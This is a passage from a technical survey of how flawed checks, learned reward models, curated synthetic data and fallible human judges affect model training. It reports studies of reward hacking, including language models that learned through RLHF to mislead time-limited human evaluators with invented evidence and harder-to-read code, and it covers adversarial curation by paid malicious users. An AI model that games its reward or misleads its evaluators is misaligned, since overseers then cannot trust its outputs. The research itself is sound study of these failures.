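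The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The generous check did damage in all ten replication runs, which used different software, and some of which used a different model. However, the loss compared with exact scoring was 0.02 to 0.10, against about 0.22 in the original runs. Five planned attempts to explain the difference failed.

### Why the leaks in real tests did little harm

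Researchers planted most of the errors described so far, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested errors that occur naturally. Zhang preregistered the main analysis and trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on 250 MBPP exercises for 400 steps. Two sets of runs differed only in their tests: one used the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests instead.

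The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two sets of models differed by 0.20 points on new exercises. The upper statistical bound on that difference was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set beforehand. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that the larger test suite rejected and found that about 48% were actually wrong, so training had rewarded many real bugs without making the model measurably worse.

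The share of wrong programs that earned a reward did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model was already making and did not teach it to exploit the tests. He limits the conclusion to small models, short programs and short runs. Gupta and Joshi also found no growth in a longer run of 800 steps.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer an explanation for the conflict with the planted errors. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems and varied the number of problems on which the check accepted the same wrong answer. The check accepted exactly one wrong answer per problem, so its overall error rate stayed fixed. Because all the problems share the model's weights, training on one affects the others. Training on a problem makes the shared wrong answer more likely on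 every problem if the check accepts it there, and less likely if the check rejects it.

When the check accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell from about 13% to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share rose to an average of 16%, and true accuracy was 84% instead of 97%. That rise is within the margin of error, but with a larger learning rate the share rose by 60 points. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the result did not depend on whether the problems shared a wrong answer. Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to the check that removed the same number of errors, and true accuracy differed by up to 38 points depending on which errors were removed.

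This explanation would fit Zhang's result, since bugs in short programs tend to be specific to one exercise. In the largest category of rewarded errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. A planted word earns a reward on every problem. But the multiplication model has only about 100,000 parameters, and Li and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis.

Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the literature as a whole that the harm depends less on how often a check errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. The model's behavior at the start of training matters because it can't repeat an error it never makes. Wrong answer keys are an intermediate case. When Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers with a model's own wrong answers, average accuracy declined steadily rather than collapsing suddenly, falling by 1.5 points with 10% of the labels wrong and by 9.8 with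 all of them wrong.

Reliance on Qwen models weakens the evidence on both sides of the dispute. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from this family. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers disagree about why, but the model may have already seen the test problems. If so, its scores could rise regardless of the quality of the check, and experiments with it would understate how much errors in the check harm training.

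### Accepted errors don't show up in the training record

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that, in general, developers can't detect such errors even by monitoring training closely. Two worlds could have the same model, problems and check, but with every accepted answer correct in one and some wrong in the other. The check returns the same rewards in both, so the model learns the same things and the logs are identical. A monitor that relies on the logs alone therefore can't distinguish the two worlds, however detailed the logs are.

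The proof assumes no other knowledge of what a correct answer looks like. Shafayat and colleagues noticed that their majority-voting model had collapsed when they read its answers and saw nonsense, but their reading added new information from a human judge. Plausible wrong answers would have been harder to spot. Moya and colleagues also prove that no automatic adjustment based only on the logs can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

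Their remedy is to audit some accepted answers to find out which are really correct. They then adjust each training step to make the audited errors less likely, and remove any part of the adjustment that would change the overall acceptance rate. If the model passes the check as often as before but fewer of its accepted answers are wrong, it must be giving more correct answers. This reasoning assumes that the check never rejects a correct answer.

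They tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, using a task of rewriting a string of digits and a check that looked at only part of each result. They deliberately started with a model trained on equal numbers of correct answers and wrong answers that the check accepted. After ordinary GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Accuracy was 97.2% with audits of every accepted answer and 95.2% with audits of a random quarter of them. The quarter result is encouraging, but the formal guarantee doesn't apply to it because the guarantee requires audits to cover every accepted error the model might make.

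Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers is also a lot of work. If a run produced 100,000 accepted answers and each audit took a person five minutes, the audits would take more than 2,000 hours. Egashira and colleagues tried using a perfect checker on some steps and the flawed one on the rest. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to delay a run that would otherwise have plateaued, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step.

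Auditing the check before training takes fewer resources. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and noted which ones passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. This predicted fairly well which exercises' tests would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removes about half of the rewarded errors. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring how often a check gives the higher score to the worse of two answers, and whether its scores are too high or too low. In their experiments, these two measurements and a short trial run predicted the type of failure but not its severity. Both methods need a more reliable judge to compare against, and they work best if the model already makes the errors that matter.

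### When the judge is a learned reward model

A learned reward model gives scores instead of a pass or fail, so a higher score is nearly always possible. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far developers can push such a score before true quality falls. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then selected answers with a small model and scored the results with the large one.

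One way to select is best-of-n, which means sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The larger n is, the further the selected answers are from the model's ordinary output. A standard measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n is:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Gao and colleagues write d for its square root and found that the true reward, counted from the starting point, closely follows the curve:

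true reward = d × (α − βd)

Here α (alpha) describes how quickly selection improves the answers at first, and β (beta) describes how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the measured reward keeps rising. The table shows the curve for invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
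| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, the first ten samples bring most of the benefit, and going from 100 to 60,000 removes a third of that benefit. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different curve, d × (α − β log d). A penalty for moving away from the original model did not improve the trade-off in these experiments and acted much like stopping early. Because the stand-in for human judgement was itself a reward model, the study can't show errors that both models share, so real over-optimisation could be worse.

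Beirami and colleagues (2024) later showed that the distance formula gives an upper limit, which is not always the exact distance. For example, if a model can give only one answer to a question, the best of 1,000 samples is that same answer, so the distance is zero, but the formula gives 5.9.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and relied on the lower of their scores for each answer. In their tests, this practically eliminated the decline under best-of-n. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the reward models share some of their errors.

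Keeping a model close to the original during training doesn't guarantee safety either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the measured reward can rise without limit, with almost no gain in true quality, if extreme overestimates are not rare enough. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives one answer a score of a million. A model that gives this answer once in a thousand attempts raises its average reward by 1,000, even though its other 999 answers are no better.

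Learned judges have become more important as RLVR spreads to tasks without answer keys, but Gupta and Joshi report serious failures. In one experiment with a language model as the judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the same short phrase. In another, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Scoring each reasoning step does not fully solve the problem. When one such scorer supplied the reward for whole answers, a small model's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 71% to 31%.

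A learned judge can still work well if it ranks answers correctly. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, a language model judge passed an audit against the exact scores, and the model trained with it did as well as models trained on the exact scores.

When a judge grades answers with a rubric, both the criteria and the judge's verdicts can be wrong. In one study of medical questions, a weak judge gave credit for more and more criteria as training went on, and the share of this new credit that was wrong grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. But when other judges compared the answers without the rubric, they still preferred those of the original, untrained model on 78% of prompts.

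## What selection by preference removes

A filter can change how common each kind of output is, but it can't add a kind that the generator no longer produces. For any type of output, one round of filtering gives:

new share = old share × (acceptance rate for that type / overall acceptance rate)

A share of zero therefore stays at zero, whoever or whatever does the judging.

Filtering by preference can quickly shrink the share of a rare type of output. Suppose the type makes up 1% of a model's outputs and passes the filter 50% of the time, while everything else passes 90% of the time. Each round of filtering and retraining multiplies the odds of the rare type by 5/9, so its share falls to 0.56% after one round and to about 0.05% after five. A developer who then draws 1,000 training examples has a 59% chance of getting none of the rare type. Five rounds with the pass rates reversed could restore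 the type before it is lost in this way, but no filter can restore it afterwards.

A rare type's share of the data can shrink in this way even if every verdict is right, because the generator may be worse at producing that type. Preferences can have the same effect even when every output is acceptable, because people still favor some over others.

### Picking one output of several

Midjourney, an image generator, shows users four pictures for each prompt and lets them choose one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset collects these chosen pictures. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) work out what happens when models repeatedly train on data selected in this way, which is known as curation.

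In their theory, a user sees K outputs, each with a reward r that measures how much users like it. The user picks one at random, with these chances:

chance of picking output i = exp(rᵢ) / [exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_K)]

Users are twice as likely to pick an output as one whose reward is 0.69 lower, because exp(0.69) is about 2. The next model trains only on the picks and is assumed to reproduce their distribution exactly, which leaves out the sampling and fitting errors that cause ordinary collapse.

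Suppose a model produces two types of picture equally often, and users favour one type two to one. The table shows the favoured type's share of the model's output.

| Round | Users pick from 2 | Users pick from 4 | Users pick from very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58% | 63% | 67% |
| 2 | 66% | 74% | 80% |
| 3 | 74% | 83% | 89% |
| 4 | 80% | 89% | 94% |
| 5 | 86% | 94% | 97% |

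In the last column, the odds double every round and reach 32:1 after five. The odds change more slowly when users have fewer pictures to choose from, because sometimes all the pictures they see are of the same type. If users pick from K pictures, no output's probability can grow more than K-fold in one round. With four pictures, a type that starts at one in a million therefore needs at least ten rounds to become the majority.

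Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round raises the average of exp(r) by at least:

(K − 1)/K × variance of exp(r) / highest value of exp(r)

The improvement is proportional to the variance because selection can favor some outputs over others only if their rewards differ. In the last column of the table, the average rises by 0.17 in the first round but by only 0.015 in the sixth, when few pictures of the less popular type remain. In the long run the variance vanishes, and the model produces only outputs with the highest reward the original model could reach.

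Some variety can survive selection by preference, because outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions. If users cared only about sharpness, the sharpest pictures of cats and dogs would stay in the ratio they had at the start. But exact ties are probably rare, and a slight preference is enough to break them. If users favour one type by 1.1 to 1 in each round, its odds relative to the other grow 117-fold in 50 rounds.

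The loop is also a hidden form of preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's choices. They then tune the generator to maximise the average reward minus a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the original model. The best solution multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the output's reward, and rescales. When K is very large, each round of picking multiplies the probability by exp(r) before rescaling, so t rounds multiply it by exp(tr). Therefore t rounds of curation give the same model as RLHF with β = 1/t. Five rounds correspond to a penalty weight of 0.2, and fifty to 0.02. This weight, which a developer chooses in RLHF, falls with every round of the loop without anyone deciding to lower it.

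### Curated images, with and without real ones

To test the theory, Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as planes, cats and ships. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images and a simulated user kept 2,500, using rewards from a classifier that was right 92% of the time.

When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed a plane, planes came to dominate within ten rounds. Another test rewarded the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the answer was. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Selecting for recognisable images therefore also selected for certain subjects, and the class shares drifted further and further apart.

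Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, improved, but FID, the statistical distance from the real images, got much worse. Ferbach and colleagues attribute the worse FID mostly to the unequal class shares.

They then repeated the confidence test with training sets that were two thirds real and one third curated. The class shares stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before it levelled off.

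Mixing in real data gives stability because it sets a minimum share for each type. If real data make up two thirds of every training set, a type can't fall below two thirds of its share in the real data, however much users dislike it, so the rare type in the opening example would never drop below 0.67%. In the two-type case with very many pictures to choose from, the favoured type would settle at 58% if two thirds of the data were real, at 64% if half were, and at 91% if a tenth were. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can move from the real data, but only when the curated share is below 1/K, which is a quarter if users pick from four pictures.

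### Judges who disagree

All the users in this theory share the same reward. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies two judges with different preferences. The first judge makes each pick with probability q, and otherwise the second does. The paper proves that the model can settle on a mixture of both judges' favourites without any real data, and that the first judge's favourites get a share close to q.

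The proof assumes that the two judges' favourites form separate groups and that the original model produces some of each. It also assumes that the judges choose from very many outputs and that retraining is exact. Outputs that neither judge favours must lose share in every round, so they still vanish.

Whether a type of picture survives also depends on how strongly the judges disagree. Suppose there are two types and each judge favours a different one by ten to one. If the first judge makes 30% of the picks, the type that judge favours settles at about 26% of the pictures. If each judge's preference is only two to one, that type disappears. Once it is rare, its share doubles among the first judge's picks and halves among the second's, so each round multiplies its share by an average of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × ½ = 0.95. It would survive only if the first judge made more than a third of the picks.

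Averaging the judges' scores is different from having the judges take turns. An average is a single reward, so Ferbach and colleagues' result applies. If each judge prefers its own type ten to one, and the first judge has a weight of 30% and the second 70%, the averaged reward favours the second judge's type by about 2.5 to one. Starting from equal shares, the first judge's type would fall to 1% in five rounds. A developer who combines several reward models into one score therefore doesn't get the protection that Falahati and colleagues describe.

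When the judges' favourites are well separated, the final mixture is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for compromise in game theory. It maximises the product of the judges' gains, with each gain raised to the power of that judge's share of the picks, so the fairness of the compromise depends on those shares.

Falahati and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 experiment again for 25 rounds, using judges that each favoured one class. The table shows the results, and its last column converts their entropy figures into the number of equally common classes that would be just as varied.

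| Judges | FID (lower is better) | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100.0 | 1.0 |
| Two, with 10% and 90% of the picks | 90.1 | 1.0 |
| Two, with 30% and 70% | 83.2 | 1.0 |
| Two, with 40% and 60% | 80.2 | 2.2 |
| Two, with equal shares | 77.6 | 3.0 |
| Five, with equal shares | 35.9 | 5.4 |

More judges clearly helped, but minority preferences were poorly preserved. When the judges' favourites are well separated, the theory predicts that a judge who makes 30% of the picks will keep about 30% of the images, but the measured entropy implies that more than 99% of the images were in one class. The gap may have arisen because retraining on 2,500 images is far from the exact retraining in the proof, or because the judges' preferences were too weak, but the experiment doesn't show which was responsible.

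Further tests used learned reward models as judges. One used three models of what people like in images. The FID (lower is better) was about 44 with all three judges, 52 to 58 with two, and 60 to 72 with one. Without the judge of aesthetic quality, variety in aesthetic quality fell about as far as with a single judge.

The test closest to chatbot training ran for 30 rounds on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with one judge for helpfulness and one for safety. Selecting for only one of these qualities reduced the other. Alternating between the judges kept both qualities competitive, and about 60% of the word pairs in the output were distinct, compared with 47% to 49% with a single judge. Perplexity on held-out text, which rises as a model degrades, still grew, but less than with one judge.

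### Verifiers that know only part of the data

A verifier's preference can also be narrow by accident. Hospitals and banks often can't share their records, so each would have to check synthetic data against its own. A hospital that treats mostly elderly patients might reject accurate synthetic records of children because they look nothing like its own. Qiao, Du and colleagues study this problem in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026).

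In their theory, the model is a normal distribution. In each round, the verifier keeps a fixed share of the candidates closest to a target, and the developer adds them to all the earlier data, including the original real data. Accumulating data this way preserves nearly all the variance when there is no selection, but they prove that selection moves the average to the verifier's target and reduces the variance to zero. The proof assumes a single target and a model that starts close enough to be drawn towards it.

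The variance falls as a power of the number of rounds, quickly at first and then slowly. If the target is exactly the true average and the verifier keeps the closest 68% of the candidates, then with large samples about 20% of the original variance remains after 10 rounds, 4% after 100 and 0.8% after 1,000. A correct target doesn't prevent this loss, because the verifier discards the 32% farthest from it in every round, however alike the outputs have become. A verifier with a fixed tolerance would reject fewer candidates as the outputs became more alike.

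Keeping the real data doesn't prevent this decline because the real share shrinks as synthetic data accumulate. After 99 synthetic batches, each the size of the real set, real examples make up 1% of the data. In Ferbach and colleagues' theory, by contrast, the real share stays the same in every round.

Qiao and colleagues also ran ten rounds of selection with an image generator. They divided the real images unevenly among ten institutions, which used them only to judge the generated images. Each round, they kept a quarter of the candidates. The table shows the final FID on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which contain everyday photographs, and on CelebA, which contains celebrity faces.

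| How they selected images | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| Typical members of clusters in the generated images | 102 | 89 | 87 |
| Closest to the average local real image | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| Best match to the spread of the local real images | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| Closest to a reference combined from all institutions | 85 | 69 | 75 |
| Best coverage of all institutions' scores | 71 | 65 | 69 |

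On both sets of everyday photographs, the two methods that relied on a local sample did worse than random selection. The clustering method, which uses only the generated images, did slightly better than random. On faces, every method beat random selection. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces are so alike in structure that even a skewed sample captures their basic features. Selection also helped on CIFAR-10 when each institution had a representative sample, so the damage came from skewed local samples rather than from selection itself.

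The two best methods let institutions pool information by exchanging proxies computed from their images instead of the images. The more the selection already covers an institution's data, the less credit the coverage method gives to another image that suits that institution, so images that suit neglected institutions count for more. Qiao and colleagues warn that if most of the institutions share a bias, using the pooled reference will spread that bias to all of them.

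### Variety between models

Models also train on each other's output, which can make them more alike even without selection. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) analyses networks in which each model trains on its own real data and on unfiltered output from the others. It measures diversity as the variance between the models' average outputs, not the variety within any one model.

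They assume that the network has a state in which retraining changes nothing, and they study the models' behaviour near that state. Their simplest result also assumes that links are equally strong in both directions, that every model uses the same proportion of synthetic data, and that each model fits its training data perfectly. In that case:

diversity between models ≤ diversity between their real datasets / (1 + λμ)²

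Here λ is the ratio of synthetic to real data, and μ measures how well connected the network is. Suppose four models use equal amounts of real and synthetic data. If they draw their synthetic data evenly from all four, μ is 1 and at most 25% of the original diversity remains. If they form two pairs and take only 10% of their synthetic data from the other pair, μ is 0.2 and at most 69% remains.

Wei and colleagues tested four image generators, three of which had real images from only two or three CIFAR-10 classes. As predicted, the generators became more alike when they used more synthetic data or were more densely linked. Generators that trained only on their own output were an exception, but their differences came from instability rather than useful variety.

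Uniformity across generators differs from the loss that curation causes, because a generator's own variety may grow as it becomes more like the others. For example, a generator that has seen only cats and deer can learn about frogs from another generator's output. Users who dislike one generator's style would still find fewer alternatives.

### Damage or purpose

Ferbach and colleagues describe curation as ending in both a loss of diversity and maximum human preference. Whether the lost variety matters depends on what was lost. If users never pick pictures of hands with six fingers, selection removes those pictures as intended and brings the model closer to the real data. But if the model is meant to represent its source, losing rare but valid types damages it, even if every user prefers the result.

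Repeated curation can also go beyond what users want, which is a stronger objection than loss of fidelity to the source. A user who likes one output best on one occasion doesn't necessarily want the others to disappear. In the two-type case, users choose the less popular type in a third of direct comparisons. After one round of picking from a very large number of pictures, the model produces that type a third of the time, matching their choices. After five rounds, it produces that type only 3% of the time, although users' tastes haven't changed.

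The people who choose may also differ from the people who will use the model. Ferbach and colleagues point to a dataset of image ratings whose raters, according to its documentation, lacked diversity and came mostly from rich Western countries. Selection may also remove an answer that few people favour today but that a later verifier would select, which is why the fall in pass@k was a problem for models that judged themselves.

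### Comparing the remedies

Stopping after fewer rounds or letting users pick from fewer outputs reduces both the loss and the improvement. The other remedies protect different things and require different knowledge from the developer.

Mixing in a fixed share of real data protects every type those data contain, including types nobody has thought to list. It also limits how far the model can move towards users' preferences. The developer needs a supply of data known to be real, and the method does not protect types missing from that supply.

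A quota keeps each chosen type of output at a set share without lowering the standard for accepting it. In the opening example, a developer who wants 100,000 accepted outputs, 1% of them of the rare type, must generate 200,000 candidates to find enough rare ones that pass. Without the quota, about 112,000 would be enough. Quotas require the developer to recognise the types, and they don't protect variety within a type. Yi and colleagues selected the best images separately for each digit, and their model still became worse at accounting for real handwriting.

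Using several judges requires neither real data nor a list of types. It protects only outputs that at least one judge strongly favours, and that judge must make many of the picks. On CIFAR-10, even 30% of the picks was not enough. Using several judges is therefore better for preserving known differences in taste than for protecting rare cases, which no judge may happen to favour.

A developer can combine these remedies, for example by setting quotas for important types, letting several judges choose within each type, and mixing in real data for everything else. If the generator has stopped producing a type, examples of it still have to come from another source.

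## Where human judges err, are influenced or run out of time

Human judges accept wrong answers and reject right ones. They may copy a model's verdict or act for a rival company, and their tastes can shift with what they see. Paying them also costs far more than generating the output they judge. Yet Ferbach and colleagues' theory of curation assumes that every pick truly reflects what someone likes, and many filtering experiments treat human labels as the right answers.

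### How often people accept wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people misjudged a model's output before and after its preference training. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the story. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers took the correct verdicts from untimed readers for the reading task and from a much larger set of tests for the programming task.

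The reading model was trained against one of two learned reward models. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

| Task and training reward | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
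| Reading, reward model for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 points more of the models' output after training, although the models were hardly more accurate. They spent as long or slightly longer on the trained models' output, so laziness doesn't explain their errors. Lack of time may well explain some of them, since reading 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour at an ordinary pace. Even before the models were trained, evaluators did only slightly better than chance.

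The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow. One of its wrong programs passed all the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full test set, compared with 58% for the untrained model's attempt.

Errors on this scale would badly weaken a filter. Suppose 40% of a model's programs are correct and evaluators accept 70% of the correct ones. With the false-accept rates in the last row, 61% of the accepted programs would be correct before preference training and only 49% after it.

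### Did preference training cause the rise?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training setup produced much of this effect. The code cut each story to about 480 tokens before passing it to the model. In their test, GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no part of the story, so they could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded.

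They reran the reading task with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they removed the text but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The model therefore learned so little because the text was missing, while the newer model or the reasoning also helped to remove the reward hacking.

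Chandna and colleagues found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their critique casts doubt on the size of the increase, but not on the results from before that training, when evaluators already accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong outputs.

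Two studies from 2026 suggest that people do better on plain right-or-wrong questions than on finer ones. In one, a small pilot titled *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, the author and a language model separately judged how well other models handled questions that the available knowledge only partly covered. In one round they disagreed twelve times. On rereading, the author found five errors of their own and three clear errors by the model, and called the other four cases borderline. Both could tell whether a model had answered, but both struggled to notice when an answer slightly overstated the facts, for example by dropping the word "most". The author alone settled the disagreements, so these counts are rough.

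*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) compared language models with native speakers of eleven languages, who judged 179 worked answers. The raters agreed on whether an answer was right but not on why a wrong one had failed. They had the correct number in front of them, which made it easy to judge whether an answer was right. The study had only one reviewer per language, so it can't show how well two people would agree. Still, it gives developers a reason to be careful with training data that label the type of error.

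### When a human judgement comes from a model

Human feedback is useful partly because people know things the generator doesn't. That advantage shrinks if they ask a language model to judge for them. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, used a language model when asked to summarise research abstracts. Using a model saves more effort on summarising than on a yes-or-no question, so the figure is a poor guide to how many annotators get their verdicts from a model today.

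More recent evidence comes from code review, where developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) used AI to write review comments, understand proposed changes and decide which ones needed attention. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company where bots wrote about half of the comments on proposed changes. The bots had their own accounts, so the researchers could tell most bot comments from human ones. An AI developer who buys labels from annotators has no such account record when an annotator pastes in a model's answer.

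Copied verdicts also make a panel of judges less useful. Suppose each person wrongly accepts 20% of bad answers, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of three people then accepts about 10%. Now suppose each annotator has a 40% chance of copying the verdict of the same language model, which accepts 60% of bad answers. A single annotator's false-accept rate rises to 36%, and a majority vote of three lowers it only to 33%, because two or three of the annotators have often copied the same verdict.

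### Judges who work for a rival

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, add malicious users to Ferbach and colleagues' model of picking one output of several. A company might, for example, pay people to choose bad pictures on a competitor's site. Let m be the malicious share of the picks, r the reward that genuine users follow and s the reward that malicious users follow. If users choose from very many outputs, the update rule gives:

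change in average exp(r) = (1 − m) × variance of exp(r) / average exp(r) + m × covariance of exp(r) and exp(s) / average exp(s)

The first term is never negative, but the second, the covariance term, is negative when malicious users tend to pick what genuine users dislike. Wei and Zhang therefore prove that the model keeps moving towards genuine preferences as long as the covariance isn't negative. If it is negative, the guarantee no longer holds, but the average falls only when the second term outweighs the first.

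A minority of malicious users can have a large effect because their preferences are stronger than those of genuine users. In the earlier example of two types of picture, genuine users favour one type two to one, and without malicious users it eventually takes over. If malicious users who favour the other type ten to one make 20% of the picks, the genuine favourite settles at about 69% of the output. It settles at 48% if they make 30% of the picks, and at 6% if they make half.

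In the experiment, simulated users ranked the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, with planes first. Wei and Zhang reversed 20% of the comparisons between pairs of images. When they chose the reversals that would do the most damage, the average reward fell round after round, and the model mostly produced the least popular classes. When they reversed the same number at random, the model still produced a fair share of planes and cars, though results varied between runs. As with automatic checks, which errors were made mattered more than how many.

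Adding real photographs moved the class shares back towards those of the real data, but not towards what users wanted. Image quality stayed about the same, so a developer checking only for blurry pictures would have missed the attack. Removing unusual votes might catch some attackers, but it could also discard votes from genuine users with minority tastes. The attack assumes that the rival knows what the target's users like and how many of its votes will end up in the training data.

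### Tastes that follow the model

A developer can mistake rising approval for improvement in the model when users have only grown used to its style. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, cite research in which biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions and AI help made people's creative work more alike. In their theory, users' preferences move a fixed fraction of the way towards the model's average output after every round.

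Without real data, the loop can provably end with the model producing a single item and users preferring exactly that item. This can happen with any item if the model and the users start close enough to it. With enough real data in every round, there is only one possible end point, whatever users liked at the start. The condition for this guarantee is extremely cautious, since at the preference strength used in the experiments it requires selected synthetic data to make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training set.

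When Wei and colleagues trained an image generator only on selected output and simulated users initially liked planes, the share of planes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially liked cats, cats came to dominate. When 90% of the training images were real photographs, the classes stayed nearly equal whichever class the users initially liked.

These runs show that real data can prevent lock-in well outside the range the theorem covers. They provide little evidence about the effect of shifting preferences, because preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output per round and already favoured the class that won. Fixed preferences should have led to almost the same result. The runs also involved no human subjects.

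A further test shows that the choice of real data matters as well as the amount. The researchers aimed to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% of the output. A training set that was half real, with all classes equally common, failed for all four. A set that was a third real succeeded because the researchers chose mostly photographs of the classes at risk. A set that was 80% real, with all classes equally common, also succeeded but cost about one and a half times as much.

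### When several models share curated data

Selection by one model's users can also affect other models, and through them the first model again. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analyse two models that train on real data, their own output and each other's output. They prove that the pair converges if real data make up enough of each training set. They also derive how the end point changes when one model gets more human-selected data, and show that this can leave that model's users less satisfied.

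For example, suppose users' picks make a model's captions one point clearer each round but also one point less detailed. A second model learns from these captions, and its output passes half of any loss of detail back to the first. Detail therefore settles two points lower, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If this feedback also lowers clarity by 0.8 points for each point of lost detail, clarity changes by 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, so users who picked clear captions end up with less clear ones.

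Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with a text model and an image model, in which the favoured quality ends up half a point lower. But with the numbers they chose, repeated retraining would move the models away from that end point, so the example shows that the formula can change sign, not that a real loop would reach that end point.

Their CIFAR-10 experiment is better evidence. It used two models, one whose simulated users liked warm colours and one whose users liked cool ones. Each model's training set was half real images and half selected synthetic ones. The researchers then added selected images to the first model's set until they made up 60% of it. This raised its users' reward when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model. In one setting with a larger share, the reward fell because more of the selected data reflected the opposite taste. A developer who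 buys or scrapes data that people have already selected therefore needs to know whose preferences guided the selection.

### The price of a kept example

Suppose a developer generates N candidates at a cost of g each and pays j to judge each one. The total is N × (g + j). If people accept a fraction a, the developer keeps aN examples, so:

price per kept example = (g + j) / a

If each example costs $0.01 to generate and $2.00 to judge, and 54% are accepted, each kept example costs $3.72. Judging accounts for more than 99% of this. The $2.00 price is realistic for short tasks, since Wen and colleagues paid $1.50 or $3 for each three-minute reading judgement, depending on whether it was correct. They paid up to $9 for a verdict on a program, and at $9 each kept example would cost $16.69.

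Some kept examples are wrong, so each correct example costs more than each kept one. An acceptance rate of 54% could mean that half the candidates are right and people accept 90% of the right ones and 18% of the wrong ones. Each correct example would then cost $4.47.

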